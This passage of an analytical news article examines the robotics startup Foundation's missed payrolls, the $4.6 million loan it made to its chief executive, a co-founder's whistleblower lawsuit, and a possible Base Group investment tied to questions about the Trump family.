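People familiar with the company also said it had kept hiring during the crisis and some new workers had never received their full pay. They said human resources staff had warned employees that they would lose their jobs for filing wage complaints with the state. If Foundation made that threat, it faced serious legal risk, because California bans employers from punishing workers who file such complaints.

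Foundation later paid a month of back wages, then missed the November payroll for most workers, according to Faisal. If the back pay covered the two paydays missed by mid-November, most employees were owed about half a month's wages at the start of December.

On 30 November the company also fired the four Los Angeles employees who had reported to LeBlanc. Pathak said it was moving their work to the San Francisco headquarters. California employers must pay all outstanding wages on the day of dismissal, so firing people doesn't always save cash quickly. An employer that wilfully misses that deadline can owe an extra day's wages for each day of delay, up to 30 days.

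### The $4.6 million loan

In August 2025 Foundation lent Pathak $4.6 million to buy a house. As the only board member at the time, he approved the loan himself. Economy Media dates the loan to 2024, but court documents and Pathak's email to staff both date it to August 2025. Property records show that in October 2025 a company with Pathak as its only principal bought a $4.6 million property in Sausalito, near San Francisco.

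Pathak says the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation". He described it as short-term, and told staff that he had put his own money into Foundation and drew only a nominal salary.

He has a point about the timing, since Foundation made the loan a year before the August 2026 shortfall and kept paying its staff in between. A loan also doesn't make a company poorer on paper, because the company swaps cash for a right to be repaid. US law bans most personal loans from publicly traded companies to their executives, but Foundation is private, so the loan was not automatically improper.

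But Foundation can't pay wages with money its chief executive owes it. LeBlanc was pressing Pathak to repay the loan in November 2026, so at least part of it was apparently still unpaid after 15 months. With 100 employees at the assumed cost, each half-monthly payroll would cost about $830,000, so $4.6 million would cover five of them, or nearly three with 200 employees. Even if the loan didn't cause the shortage, repaying it could have covered wages for weeks or months.

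The loan was also large for a company of this size, equal to 22% of everything Foundation had raised by Sacra's estimate and 42% by PitchBook's. Independent directors would probably have asked why a startup that needed cash for robots was lending so much of it, and would have wanted a repayment date, an interest rate and a claim on the house if Pathak didn't pay. None of those terms is public. Pathak also put his own money into Foundation, but the amount isn't public either. If it exceeded the loan, he could fairly say he had left the company no worse off.

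Accounts also differ on who knew about the loan. LeBlanc alleges that Foundation did not disclose it to investors, even when discussing debt during fundraising. Economy Media says other outlets reported that existing investors were aware of it. Both accounts could be true if Foundation told its existing investors but not the new ones it was approaching. The documents it gave prospective investors in 2026 should show whether it disclosed the loan to them.

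### LeBlanc's dismissal and lawsuit

Foundation dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, after he pressed for repayment and asked the company's in-house lawyer for the loan documents. He sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court on 2 December, alleging wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, unpaid wages and defamation. In his complaint, he calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and titles one section "Pathak treats Foundation's money as his own".

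Foundation accused LeBlanc of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" in its termination letter, but Business Insider, which reviewed the complaint, reported that the letter did not name a specific incident. LeBlanc denies the accusations. Foundation has said it is confident in its defence. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

The order of events helps LeBlanc. Under California's main whistleblower law, an employee must show that reporting suspected wrongdoing contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If that law applies, Foundation will need good evidence of misconduct, preferably from before LeBlanc asked about the loan. Expense records or an earlier internal investigation could provide it. A letter that names no incident is weak evidence, although companies often omit details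 from such letters on legal advice.

LeBlanc says he took his concerns about Pathak to the board. CNBC reported that Pathak was the board's only member, which may explain why the dispute ended up in court so quickly.

LeBlanc's interests also matter in judging his account. He says his dismissal put his equity at risk. Startup founders often earn their shares over several years, and a company that dismisses a founder for cause may be able to cancel some of those shares or buy them back cheaply. At the $3 billion valuation Pathak wanted, 1% of Foundation would be worth $30 million. LeBlanc therefore has a strong financial reason to contest the grounds for his dismissal, but he also has a reason to avoid scaring off investors, because his shares could become worthless if the company fails.

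As president, LeBlanc was also in a good position to know about the $7 million he says Foundation owes vendors and creditors. But he is now suing the company, and a list of unpaid invoices would be better evidence.

Sethi has also left Foundation, so Pathak is the only one of the three founders still there. When and why Sethi left has not been reported. Tribe remains a lead investor, so Sethi may still have a say in whether Foundation gets more money.

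### Base Group's possible $150 million

In emails to staff, Pathak presented an investment from Base Group, a Seoul-based conglomerate, as likely. He told them the money could arrive as early as December or January. A Base spokesperson confirmed only that the group was considering an investment, "recognizing the long-term value and growth potential of humanoid robotics". Pathak had good reason to sound optimistic, because he needed the staff to keep working without pay.

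Pathak says Base's chairman, Kim Seong-jip, sees humanoids as a way to relieve labour shortages across the group's businesses. Base could become a customer as well as an investor, but Pathak's emails, as reported, don't mention an order. As part of the deal, Base would set up a joint venture to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. The Korea Times mentions no other terms, so the share price, any board seats and any conditions for payment are unknown.

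The joint venture would do little to make the Phantom cheaper. Even if all 88 kg of an MK2 were aluminium, the metal would cost $440 at $5 a kilogram. Making a 3 kWh battery takes roughly 2 kg of lithium carbonate, which costs $40 at $20 a kilogram. Most of a robot's cost comes from turning raw materials into motors, gearboxes and battery cells. The venture could give Foundation a secure supply and Base another customer, but Foundation mainly needs cash.

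If the full $150 million arrived, Foundation could pay the alleged $7 million in debts and fund 100 employees for a year at the assumed cost, with $123 million left. That would build 820 robots at the $150,000 unit cost reported for the MK1, or more if the MK2 is cheaper. This would be enough to start the small-scale production planned for 2027, but it is 1.6% of the 50,000 robots originally planned.

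At a $3 billion valuation that included the new money, $150 million would buy 5% of Foundation. Base could reasonably ask for a much larger stake, because Foundation has few alternatives. Base would also want to examine the loan, the lawsuit and the unpaid wages before investing, which could take longer than Pathak suggested.

A national-security review could delay the deal further. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a Treasury-led group of government departments, can review foreign investments in companies that make sensitive technology. The first stage of a full review can take 45 days. Whether this investment needed one would depend on the Phantom's export classification and the rights Base received. If it did, officials serving under President Trump would be reviewing a deal that could benefit his son.

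### The senators' questions about Base

Base's connections with the Trump family predate Foundation. In 2017 a Base subsidiary agreed to import wine from the family's vineyard. Base hosted Eric Trump in Seoul in February 2026, and in August the Trump Organization announced a golf course in South Korea in partnership with Base.

That month Democratic senators asked Base to explain its $2 million payment to the Trump Organization in 2025. They asked whether the payment was connected to Base's efforts to get relief from US tariffs on aluminium, and said that such an exchange would be an "egregious example of Trump Administration corruption". Base did not address the senators' questions in its statement to Reuters, and the Trump Organization did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

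The senators raised the possibility of an exchange in their letter but did not prove one, and Base's long business relationship with the family is another possible explanation for the payment. An investment in Foundation would make the question more pressing because it could rescue a company in which Eric Trump holds shares. His spokesperson had earlier told the Financial Times that he has "no involvement" in Foundation's management, strategic decisions or government contract work. Even if that is true, he could profit from the deal as a shareholder.

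Pathak had been looking for money at a $3 billion valuation for at least ten months without closing a deal. If Base accepted that valuation after the missed paydays and the founders' dispute, the investment would need a convincing commercial explanation. A much lower price, with board seats and strict controls on spending, would look more like an ordinary rescue.

Foundation also needs enough money to survive until Base decides. Faisal reports that it has discussed another bridge loan with three or four venture firms, including Tribe. If Tribe lends and Base withdraws, Tribe will probably lose the new money as well as its original investment, but if Tribe refuses, Foundation may lose its engineers before Base decides. A cautious lender could ask Pathak to repay the $4.6 million first.
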